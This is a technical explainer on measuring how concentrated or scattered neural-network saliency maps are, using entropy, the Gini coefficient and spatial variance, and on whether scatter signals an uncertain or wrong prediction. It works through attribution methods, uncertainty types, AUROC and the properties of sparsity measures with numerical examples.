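# Entropy, Gini and spatial-spread measures of saliency maps as signals of uncertainty in neural networks

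## Attribution maps and the uncertainty of a prediction

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture's pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores how much each pixel contributed to one of those probabilities, and is usually shown as a heat map over the picture. The attribution may be concentrated in one small patch or scattered across the picture. Entropy and the Gini coefficient measure how evenly it is divided among the pixels, and spatial variance measures how far it spreads from its own centre. Researchers have used these measures as signs that a network is uncertain or wrong, and also as signs that it relies on few inputs.

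Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran Google's Inception network on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, so its top answer was wrong. Each class had its own map, and the one for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which partly explains the mistake. An attribution map is therefore specific to one network, one input and one output, and two classes can have quite different maps for the same picture. The same idea also works for the words of a text or the columns of a table.

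### How attribution methods produce a map

An attribution method is the procedure that computes the scores. The oldest method in common use takes input gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, but where the score has levelled off, the derivatives are zero even for pixels the score depends on.

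Integrated Gradients gets around the flat spots. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline $x'$, for pictures usually a black image, and move in a straight line to the real picture $x$, collecting the gradient of the output $F$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

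The Integrated Gradients scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in the output between the baseline and the picture. In the paper's one-variable example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the plain gradient is 0, but Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1, the full change in the output.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) traces the class score back to the last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels. This layer holds a stack of small grids that respond to different visual patterns. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and sets every negative total to zero.

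LIME and SHAP need no gradients. LIME, developed by Ribeiro's group, divides the picture into patches of similar pixels called super-pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the class probability for each altered picture. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights, and each patch's weight is its score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values by starting from the model's average output and revealing the features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the expected output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders, and the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average. Computing the values exactly is rarely practical, so software approximates them, in one variant with a regression much like LIME's.

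Entropy can only be computed from non-negative numbers, so a map with signed values requires a decision about what to do with the negative ones. Raw gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give signed values. A positive LIME weight counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it. Simonyan and colleagues draw their maps using absolute values and, for a colour picture, keep the largest of the three channels. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values.

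The methods also differ in resolution. A Grad-CAM map for the VGG network is a 14 × 14 grid of values, which software enlarges by interpolation to the size of the picture. Gradients and Integrated Gradients give each pixel its own value, and their maps look grainier. LIME is also coarse, because it gives all the pixels in a super-pixel the same score. The user caps the number of super-pixels with a nonzero score, so the concentration of a LIME map depends partly on that choice. Ribeiro and colleagues set the cap at ten for the guitar picture.

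There is no ground truth for checking a saliency map. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the online book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, applies several attribution methods to the same images and gets maps that disagree about which parts mattered. This is a problem for measures of concentration, because an oddly scattered map could come from an odd decision or from a poor attribution method.

### What it means for a prediction to be uncertain

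*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) divides the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, when the picture is noisy or could fairly be given more than one label, as with the dog and the guitar. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and is high where the training data held few or no examples. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has epistemic uncertainty when it is shown a horse, which is an out-of-distribution input.

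Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty requires several versions of the network, for instance copies trained from different random starting weights. The entropy of the class probabilities, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measures uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the versions' averaged probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average of the versions' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

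If two versions of a network both predict "dog 0.5, cat 0.5", the total uncertainty is one bit. Each version also has one bit of uncertainty by itself, so the total is all aleatoric. If one version instead predicts "dog" with probability 1 and the other predicts "cat" with probability 1, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 to 0.5 and the total is still one bit. But neither version is uncertain by itself, so the total is all epistemic. A single ordinary network doesn't allow this comparison, and Wang and colleagues hold that its output probabilities can capture only the aleatoric part.

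Those probabilities can also mislead in a simpler way. Confidence here means a score from the model's output, most often the probability of its top class. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives at 0.7 are right. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a VGG-16 network correctly labelled a bowl of ramen "soup bowl" with a probability of 50 per cent, but labelled an octopus "eel" with 70 per cent. Two pictures cannot establish poor calibration, but here the wrong answer had a higher probability than the right one. Errors like this are the reason for wanting a second signal besides confidence.

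### Failure detection and AUROC

Failure detection means ranking predictions to separate the wrong ones from the correct ones without using the labels. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and an uninformative one has 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank wrong predictions above correct ones. In the five invented predictions below, "scatter" stands for any measure between 0 and 1 that rises as the attribution map spreads out.

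| Prediction | Confidence | Scatter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | correct |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | correct |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | wrong |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | correct |
| E | 0.40 | 0.60 | wrong |

Pairing each of the three correct predictions with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. Confidence ranks the correct prediction higher in five of them, failing on D against C, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scatter, where lower is better, also ranks five pairs correctly but fails on B against E. Confidence minus scatter ranks all six correctly. A score that is no better than confidence alone can therefore still be useful if it misranks different pairs.

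AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.83, so a badly calibrated network can still be good at ranking its errors below its correct predictions.

### Spread within a map, variation between maps, and maps of uncertainty

Three lines of research use the words "attribution", "uncertainty", "variance" and "entropy" for different things. Concentration measures how unevenly the scores in a single map are distributed over the features, for one network, one input and one output.

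Other researchers compare several maps of the same input. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) trained classifiers that give a range of outputs for one picture, either by using several copies of the network or by switching off parts of it at random on each run. They computed a map for every output, then calculated the mean, the standard deviation, and the standard deviation divided by the mean at each pixel. A high ratio means that the pixel's importance varies widely between maps relative to its mean. They call this variation explanation uncertainty and state that it is unrelated to explaining why a prediction is uncertain.

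Disagreement between maps is also independent of how concentrated each map is. If five networks each put all the attribution on a different pixel, the maps would disagree severely, though each would be as concentrated as possible. The networks could also produce identical maps that spread the attribution evenly over the picture. A single fixed network can have varying maps too if the attribution method samples at random, as LIME does. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

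VOICE (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) comes closer to measuring concentration and is easily confused with a measure of it. The method uses a single network. If the network has answered "bull mastiff", VOICE computes a map for each other class whose probability exceeds a tiny threshold, showing what favours bull mastiff over that class. It then takes the variance of these maps at every pixel and summarises the resulting variance map by the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation across the pixels. On 500 ImageNet photographs, with VGG-16 and Grad-CAM, this ratio averaged 0.79 for correct predictions and 0.95 for wrong ones. It was higher for wrong predictions with all six networks and all four attribution methods that Prabhushankar and AlRegib tried.

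That ratio measures the spread of the variance map, not of the ordinary attribution map. A difference between two averages also doesn't show how well the two groups can be separated, as an AUROC would, because the groups may overlap heavily.

Enlarging a coarse map can distort their other measure, the overlap between the variance map and the attribution map. For the Swin Transformer with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, the overlap was 14 per cent lower on wrong predictions, against the trend for the other networks. Prabhushankar and AlRegib put this down to interpolation from a 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224 pixels, which creates false overlaps. When they raised the cut-off for counting a pixel from 0.1 to 0.5, the overlap became 25 per cent higher on wrong predictions.

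Uncertainty attribution aims to identify the pixels that raise a model's predictive uncertainty. In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) applied Integrated Gradients to a photograph from a set of dogs and cats, using the entropy of the class probabilities instead of the score for one class. The resulting map marked a leash and a human hand as the parts that raised the entropy. This entropy is calculated over two classes, while attribution entropy, which measures how concentrated a map is, is calculated over thousands of pixels. Neither determines the other. For example, a network can give "dog" and "cat" equal probabilities because of one small patch.

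### Two readings of concentration, and a doubt about both

On one interpretation, a concentrated saliency map indicates low uncertainty. Attribution should fall mostly in one place when the network has detected decisive evidence, and spread across the input when it has not. Scattered maps would then flag predictions worth checking.

On the other reading, a concentrated map is a sign that the model relies on few inputs, which is often a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a support vector machine that classified newsgroup messages as "Christianity" or "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. Explanations of its predictions gave weight to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them labelled "Atheism". Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same two subjects. If a prediction depends on a few header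 words, the concentrated map counts in its favour on the first reading but against it on the second.

Both readings can be true at once, since a shortcut can make a model confident and accurate on familiar data but useless elsewhere. The second reading needs some care with images, however, because a single cue can cover a large area. Ribeiro's group also deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow may cover half a photograph, and a map that marks all of it will look scattered.

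It is unclear whether concentration shows either thing. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary attribution explains the score of a class and often fails to explain wrong predictions with high uncertainty. Sundararajan and colleagues give a sharper example, though they use it to compare attribution methods. A model returns the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the case to explain. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, which gives the most concentrated map possible. For the same model, inputs and output, SHAP gives the most even map possible, because it averages over the orders in which the inputs change and assigns exactly half the output to each.

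## How entropy, the Gini coefficient and spatial variance are computed

For a colour picture, an attribution method usually returns three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, and some of them may be negative. To measure concentration, a researcher first reduces these to a single non-negative value $a_i$ for each pixel, and then divides every value by the total. This gives shares that sum to one:

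$$p_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Entropy, the Gini coefficient and spatial variance are computed from these shares. The steps before this computation can change the result as much as the choice of formula.

### From raw scores to shares

Suppose a pixel scores +2 in the red channel, −2 in the green and 0 in the blue. Adding these scores gives 0, so the pixel does not show up in the map. Taking absolute values before adding gives 4, and keeping only the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives 2. Adding the signed scores still suits Integrated Gradients, because the pixel scores then sum to the change in the output.

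Negative scores remain after the channels are merged, and there are several ways to remove them. For four features with scores of 4, −3, 1 and 0, the results are as follows (the formulas come below):

| Treatment | Shares | Entropy (nats) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values | 0.50, 0.375, 0.125, 0 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Keep only positive values | 0.80, 0, 0.20, 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
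| Subtract the minimum | 0.50, 0, 0.29, 0.21 | 1.03 | 0.39 |

Taking absolute values counts evidence against the class as use of the feature, which makes sense when measuring how many inputs the network relies on. Keeping only the positive values shows where the evidence for the class lies, and Grad-CAM already does this. Subtracting the minimum is harder to defend. Software often does it when turning a map into an image, but in this example it gives a fifth of the attribution to a feature that had none, and nothing to the feature with the second-largest effect.

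A Grad-CAM map can also be zero everywhere, if all its weighted totals are negative. The shares are then undefined because the map sums to zero. Programs often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid an error, but the entropy then comes out as 0, the same value as for a perfectly concentrated map, so all-zero maps need separate handling.

### Entropy and the effective number of features

Attribution entropy is the Shannon entropy of the shares, the same formula as for class probabilities:

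$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of features and a share of zero contributes nothing. Its maximum, for a map with equal shares, is $\ln N$. The natural logarithm gives the entropy in nats. A logarithm to base 2 gives it in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret than the entropy itself. If $k$ features share the attribution equally and the rest have none, then $H = \ln k$ and $\exp(H) = k$. For an uneven map, $\exp(H)$ is the effective number of features, meaning the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy.

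Normalized entropy is $H / \ln N$. It lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. Normalizing matters when inputs differ in size, because the maximum entropy is 2.30 nats for a ten-word sentence and 4.61 nats for a hundred-word text. If two words share all the attribution equally, the entropy is 0.693 nats in both texts, but the normalized entropy is 0.30 in the short one and 0.15 in the long one. The normalized value is lower for the long text because two words are a smaller fraction of the words the network could have used.

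Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed this entropy, computed from absolute values, as a measure of an explanation's "complexity". Their other two criteria for comparing attribution methods are low sensitivity (similar inputs get similar maps) and high faithfulness (the scores match the change in output when features are replaced by neutral values). They want low complexity because people cannot process much information at once. They state that a map with equal attribution everywhere is complex even if it is faithful, so their measure was designed to capture readability, not the model's uncertainty.

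Bhatt and colleagues also show that averaging maps can raise entropy. One map in their example has scores (−1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so each has an entropy of 0. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of $\ln 2$, the maximum for two features. Averaging is a common way to reduce noise, but it can turn maps that each concentrate on a single feature into one spread evenly across features. One of their remedies starts from each map and moves one feature at a time towards the average, taking a step only if it lowers the entropy.

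*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes this measure as computationally convenient but not necessarily in line with how people think of complexity. The paper compares it with Nguyen and Martínez's "effective complexity", the smallest number of important features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance. The two can differ widely. Effective complexity requires running the model again with features removed, whereas entropy is computed from the map alone and so can't show whether the map is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses entropy, applying it to attributions for the tokens, or word pieces, that a language model reads.

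### The Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve

Economists devised the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of wealth. To apply it to a map, sort the shares from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(N)}$. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give the formula as

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)}\,\frac{N-k+\frac{1}{2}}{N}$$

The Lorenz curve ranks features from the smallest share of the attribution to the largest and plots their cumulative share against the fraction of features counted. If all shares are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal they are, the further the curve falls below that diagonal. The Gini coefficient $G$ is twice the area between the two. It is 0 when all shares are equal and $1 - 1/N$ when one of the $N$ features has all the attribution, which is 0.75 for four features and 0.98 for a 7 × 7 grid.

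Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, compute the Gini coefficient of the absolute values of Integrated Gradients. One of their datasets is MNIST, which contains pictures of handwritten digits that are mostly black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so the Gini coefficient is high whatever the network has learned. Because the coefficient partly depends on the picture, Chalasani and colleagues compare two networks on the same picture and use the difference between their coefficients.

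### Two maps on which entropy and Gini disagree

For example, saliency maps A and B each cover four features. In A, two features each have half of the attribution. In B, one feature has most of it and the other three each have a little.

| | A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | B = (0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.745 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Effective number of features | 2.00 | 2.11 |
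| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Low entropy and a high Gini coefficient both mean concentration, so A is more concentrated by entropy and B is more concentrated by the Gini coefficient. Small shares add a lot to entropy relative to their size. The three small features in B hold 21 per cent of the attribution but contribute 75 per cent of the entropy. The Gini coefficient weights each share by its rank, and the large gap between 0.79 and the other shares in B outweighs the two zeros in A.

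Entropy and the Gini coefficient can rank two maps differently only if the maps' Lorenz curves cross, as they do for A and B. The smaller half of the features holds nothing in A and 14 per cent in B, so A's curve is lower there. The smallest three features hold 50 per cent in A and only 21 per cent in B, so B's curve is lower at that point. If one curve lies below the other throughout, a series of transfers from larger shares to smaller ones turns the more concentrated map into the other. Each transfer raises entropy and lowers the Gini coefficient, so both measures must rank the maps the same way. How often the rankings differ on real maps has to be measured.

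*READ* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for video models, reports a cruder measure, the smallest fraction of cells needed to hold at least half of the total absolute attribution. This fraction is the same for A and B, one cell in four. It is a single point on the Lorenz curve, read from the top end, so it doesn't show how the remaining half is distributed. But it is easy to interpret. On three video datasets, half of READ's attribution was in 1.9 to 2.8 per cent of the cells, compared with 6.6 to 8.6 per cent for a rival method, MambaLRP.

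### Gini impurity and the variance of the values

Gini impurity is different from the Gini coefficient. It is one minus the sum of the squared shares, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, and is best known from decision trees, where it measures how mixed the classes in a group are. Impurity rises as attribution scatters, while the Gini coefficient falls. Both are 0.50 for A, but for B the coefficient is 0.54 and the impurity is 0.36. If a paper reports only "Gini", readers have to work out which measure it used and whether a high value indicates concentration or scatter.

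The variance of the shares depends on the same sum of squares. Their mean is always $1/N$, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{N^2}$$

The variance of the shares and Gini impurity therefore rank maps of the same size in opposite order. The variance is 0.0625 for A and 0.0972 for B, so B is more concentrated by this measure too.

Some authors call the variance of the shares the spatial variance of the map, although its formula doesn't use position. The term can also mean the spread of the attribution about its centre. A high variance of the shares means the attribution is concentrated, whereas a high variance about the centre means it is scattered. The variance of the values in an unscaled map also partly measures how large the scores are, because doubling every raw score quadruples that variance but leaves the shares unchanged.

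### Entropy over features and entropy of the grey levels

The "entropy" function in image-processing software usually sums over brightness levels instead of over pixels. It sorts the pixels into grey levels, commonly 256, and takes the entropy of the fractions of pixels at each level.

The two entropies can move in opposite directions. If all pixels have the same value, attribution entropy is at its maximum, but grey-level entropy is 0 because only one level occurs. For A, half of the features are at one level and half at another, so the grey-level entropy is 0.693, the same as the attribution entropy. For B, the grey-level entropy is lower than for A, at 0.562, while the attribution entropy is higher. The map (1, 0, 0, 0) also has a grey-level entropy of 0.562, because both it and B have one feature at one level and three at another. Grey-level entropy measures the variety of the values,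 so it is low for both very concentrated and very even maps and cannot be used to measure concentration.

Muşat and Andonie (2021), in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*, rescale each Grad-CAM map to grey levels from 0 to 255 before computing entropy. They consider the grey-level entropy of single pixels the most trivial option because it treats pixels as independent, and they replace it with a measure that uses position.

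### Enlargement, offsets and cut-offs

Suppose a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map is enlarged to 224 × 224 by copying each cell into a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Each share $p$ becomes 1,024 shares of $p/1024$, so the entropy rises by $\ln 1024$, or 6.93 nats, for any map. The maximum rises by the same amount, from 3.89 to 10.82. A map with an entropy of 3.0 nats therefore goes from a normalized entropy of 3.0/3.89 = 0.77 to 9.93/10.82 = 0.92, even though it shows the same pattern.

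Normalization is therefore not enough to make maps of different resolutions comparable. If all the attribution sits in one cell of the 7 × 7 grid, the normalized entropy is 0 on the grid but 0.64 after enlargement. For a 14 × 14 grid, such as VGG's, the lowest possible value after enlargement to the same size is 0.51. The normalized entropies of two networks could differ by more than 0.1 only because their last convolutional layers differ in size. The simplest fix is to compute the entropy on the original grid.

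Copying leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged because the Lorenz curve stays the same. The difference $\ln N - H$, which economists call the Theil index, also stays the same, at 0.89 for this map. Software usually interpolates between neighbouring cells instead of copying them, which smooths the map and changes the Gini coefficient slightly. For a single bright cell away from the edge, bilinear interpolation lowers the coefficient from 0.98 to about 0.96.

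A constant offset has a much larger effect on the Gini coefficient. The formula can be rewritten as

$$G = \frac{\sum_k (2k - N - 1)\,a_{(k)}}{N S}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the values before scaling. The weights $2k - N - 1$ add up to zero, so adding a constant $c$ to all $N$ values leaves the numerator alone and changes the sum in the denominator to $S + Nc$. The new coefficient is the old one multiplied by

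$$\frac{S}{S + Nc}$$

Adding 0.25 to each value in A doubles the sum and so halves the Gini coefficient, from 0.50 to 0.25. The entropy rises from 0.693 to 1.255 nats, which is 91 per cent of the maximum. On a map with 50,176 pixels, even a small constant matters, because $Nc$ may be as large as $S$. Subtracting the minimum from a signed map adds such a constant to every value. If the lowest value is above zero, subtracting it lowers every value and makes the map look more concentrated.

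Cut-offs have the opposite effect. If software sets everything below 10 per cent of the peak to zero, B loses its three small values and becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). Its entropy drops from 0.745 to 0, and its Gini coefficient rises from 0.54 to the maximum of 0.75. The cut-off therefore makes B, which was the more scattered map by entropy, as concentrated as a map can be.

The attribution method may itself have such a setting. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) follows the path from the baseline to the picture and, at each step, divides the change in output among the features in proportion to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where $g_i$ is the gradient and $\tau$ is a "temperature" set by the user. With squared gradients of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and a temperature of 10 gives 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The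 shares change even though the network and input are the same, so concentration scores from this method mean little unless the temperature is fixed.

### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Several of these effects correspond to requirements that Hurley and Rickard set out for measures of sparsity, the signal-processing term for concentration. Four of the requirements come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on income inequality, which explains the names. The table shows how concentration should respond to each change and whether three measures respond that way, with low entropy counted as high concentration.

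| Criterion | Change to the map | Concentration should | Gini coefficient | Entropy | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move attribution from a larger value to a smaller one, without swapping their order | fall | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling | Multiply all values by the same positive number | stay the same | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Add a constant to all values of an uneven map | fall | yes | yes | yes |
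| Cloning | Append an identical copy of all the values | stay the same | yes | no | no |
| Bill Gates | Let one value grow without limit | rise | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | Append a feature with a value of zero | rise | yes | no | yes, unless one feature holds everything |

The Gini column comes from Hurley and Rickard, who compared fifteen measures, proved that the Gini coefficient meets all six criteria, and found that no other measure did. The two entropy columns follow from the definitions. Moving attribution from a larger share to a smaller one always raises entropy, and so does adding a constant, because it mixes the map with a perfectly even one. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates. Entropy fails Cloning because cloning a map adds $\ln 2$ to its entropy, and enlarging a Grad-CAM map by copying is repeated cloning. Plain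 entropy fails Babies because a zero contributes nothing to the sum.

Two versions of Shannon entropy meet none of the six criteria in Hurley and Rickard's table. This result doesn't carry over to attribution entropy, because one version squares the values first and the other leaves them unscaled. Both versions also rise with scatter, while the table is meant for measures that rise with concentration.

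Another entry in the table also seems to be wrong. It lists the square root of $\sum_i p_i^2$, one of the fifteen measures, as failing Rising Tide. Adding 0.5 to each value in (1, 3, 5) lowers this measure from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires, and the same happens with any uneven map. The Hoyer measure, which is listed as satisfying Rising Tide, is a rescaled version of the same quantity. The variance of the shares depends on the sum of their squares, so it also falls when a constant is added to an uneven map.

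The Gini coefficient meets all six criteria, but how much this matters depends on the use. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning an arguable requirement for certain applications, and it has no bearing when all the maps have the same number of pixels. The Theil index, $\ln N - H$, also meets all six criteria but was not among the fifteen measures they compared. The choice of measure matters most when resolution varies. When Hurley and Rickard drew more and more values from one fixed distribution, only the Gini coefficient, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis settled on a stable value. The criteria describe what a measure of inequality should do and have no connection with whether a prediction is right.

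### Measures that use location

Hurley and Rickard also assume that reordering the values must not change the measure. Rearranging the pixels of an attribution map leaves its entropy, grey-level entropy and Gini coefficient unchanged. A map with one compact bright patch gets the same score as a map with the same pixels scattered across the image.

Spatial variance about the centre does depend on position. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position of pixel $i$, the centre of mass is $\bar{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_i p_i \mathbf{r}_i$ and the variance is

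$$V = \sum_i p_i \,\lVert \mathbf{r}_i - \bar{\mathbf{r}} \rVert^2$$

Spatial variance is an old tool of spatial statistics. *Urban Attractors* (2017) uses its square root to measure how widely the visitors to a place are spread over a city. An airport in Riyadh, which drew people from all over the city, had a larger dispersion than a residential area, which drew them from nearby.

If the four features of A are in a row at positions 1 to 4, with the two halves at positions 1 and 2, the centre is at 1.5, each half is 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25. If the halves are at positions 1 and 4 instead, the centre is at 2.5, each half is 1.5 away, and the variance is 2.25. The variance is now nine times as large, but the entropy is still 0.693 and the Gini coefficient is still 0.50. B, with its large share at position 1, has a variance of 0.80, so whether A or B is more concentrated by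 this measure depends on where A's two halves are.

A map can have high spatial variance without being even. On a 7 × 7 grid, an even map has a variance of 8, but a map with half of its attribution in each of two opposite corners has a variance of 18. If a network correctly uses two distant objects, or the two ends of one long object, its map will have high spatial variance even with attribution on very few pixels. The centre of mass of the two-corner map lies in the middle of the grid, where there is no attribution.

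The variance is in squared pixels, so it grows with resolution. Enlarging the even 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 raises its variance from 8 to 8,362.5. Dividing by the square of the picture's width removes nearly all of this effect. Faint noise is harder to correct for, because the formula squares distances and so gives great weight to attribution far from the centre. Suppose 90 per cent of the attribution is in a central blob on a 224 × 224 picture, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels in each direction, and the other 10 per cent is spread evenly over the whole picture. The blob contributes 180 to the variance and the faint background contributes 836.

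Signed scores can also put the centre of mass outside the map. For a row with a score of +3 at position 1 and −2 at position 4, the formula gives a centre of −5. The centre therefore has to be computed from the absolute values or from the positive scores alone.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, instead compute a "concentration" score by dividing each pixel's scaled attribution by its distance from the centre of mass and adding up the results. A higher score means a more compact map. For A, the score is 2 with the halves side by side and 0.67 with them at the ends. Dividing by distance reduces the influence of faraway noise, but a pixel exactly at the centre causes division by zero. The score is therefore undefined for a map with all its attribution in one pixel, which should score highest. They compute the score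 only inside a box that marks the labelled object. That works for comparing attribution methods on an annotated dataset, but a new picture whose label is in doubt has no such box.

Spatial disorder entropy, the measure that Muşat and Andonie turn to, looks at pairs of pixels. Let $H_1$ be the grey-level entropy of single pixels and $H_2$ the entropy of the pairs of grey levels found at two pixels a fixed distance and direction apart. The relative entropy for that separation is

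$$R = \frac{H_2 - H_1}{H_1}$$

$R$ is 0 if the grey level of one pixel determines that of the other, and 1 if the two are independent. Spatial disorder entropy averages $R$ over all pairs of positions. This average is close to 1 for most pictures, because distant pixels are almost independent. It is also slow to compute. Muşat and Andonie therefore use a simplified version, aura matrix entropy, which averages $R$ over only the four immediate neighbours of a pixel. They apply it to the Grad-CAM maps of successive layers in a network to trace how small patterns merge into larger ones.

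This measures disorder, not distance. If the pixels are black or white at random, $R$ for neighbouring pixels is 1. If the left half of the picture is white and the right half black, $R$ is close to 0, because neighbours nearly always match. On a chessboard of single pixels $R$ is also 0, because neighbours always differ and so each pixel determines the next, yet the white pixels are spread across the whole picture. Two large bright patches have almost the same $R$ whether they are close together or in opposite corners, although the spatial variance is much larger when they are in opposite corners.

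READ pairs its half-of-the-attribution measure with a simpler measure of location called contiguity, which is the fraction of the top sixteenth of cells that have at least one neighbour in the same group. As a check, READ also computes contiguity for a fixed map that marks the centre of the video regardless of the input, model or class. This map scores 1.00, the highest possible value.

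## The view that scattered attribution signals an uncertain or wrong prediction

When a network recognises a dog, most of its "dog" score should come from a few distinctive parts, such as the muzzle and ears. If a picture has no clear evidence for any class, the network still has to return probabilities, so the winning score has to come from many weak cues, perhaps patches of furry texture and curved edges. Attribution would be concentrated in the first case and scattered in the second, so high attribution entropy would be a sign that the network is uncertain or wrong.

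Weaker evidence scatters a saliency map only if some background attribution stays roughly constant as the evidence weakens, because dividing each score by the total removes the overall strength of the scores. Suppose every cell of a 7 × 7 map has a background attribution of 1, and a recognised object adds 50 to each of four cells. The entropy is 2.30 nats, equivalent to about 10 equally important cells. If the object adds only 5 to each of those cells, the entropy rises to 3.61 nats, or 37 cells. The object is in the same place, but the other 45 cells now have 65 per cent of the attribution instead of 18. If the background shrank in proportion to the evidence, the entropy would stay at 2.30 nats.

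This mechanism applies more to epistemic uncertainty than to aleatoric uncertainty. A photograph of a dog with a guitar has clear evidence for two classes, and the saliency map for each can be compact even when the model gives them equal probability. A picture unlike anything in the training data is more likely to have no distinctive parts.

Some researchers treat the link between scattered attribution and uncertainty as obvious. The paper *DioR* (2025), which presents a method for language models that retrieve documents, argues in an appendix that if a model pays almost equal attention to every input feature, "the system is more uncertain or chaotic". The appendix presents this as a proof, but the definition of entropy implies only that even shares of attention have high entropy. This entropy measures uncertainty about which feature would be drawn if each had a probability equal to its share.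 Data are needed to show whether the model's answer is also uncertain.

### Brain scans judged by eye

The clearest report of scattered maps on wrong predictions comes from medical imaging. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to sort brain MRI scans into three tumour types and "no tumour". A vision transformer splits an image into patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Sharma made Grad-CAM maps for the convolutional network and traced the attention weights back through the layers for the transformer. The attribution fell on the lesion when the networks identified a tumour correctly and confidently, but tended to scatter across the image or shift off the lesion when they were wrong.

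Sharma judged scatter by eye and reports no measure of it. The eight published maps all come from confident, correct predictions, and their caption describes them as qualitative aids that support no quantitative claim. The entropy in the paper's title is the entropy of the class probabilities, averaged over 20 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Excluding the 5 per cent of scans with the highest entropy raised accuracy from about 96 to 98 per cent, but this method did not use the maps.

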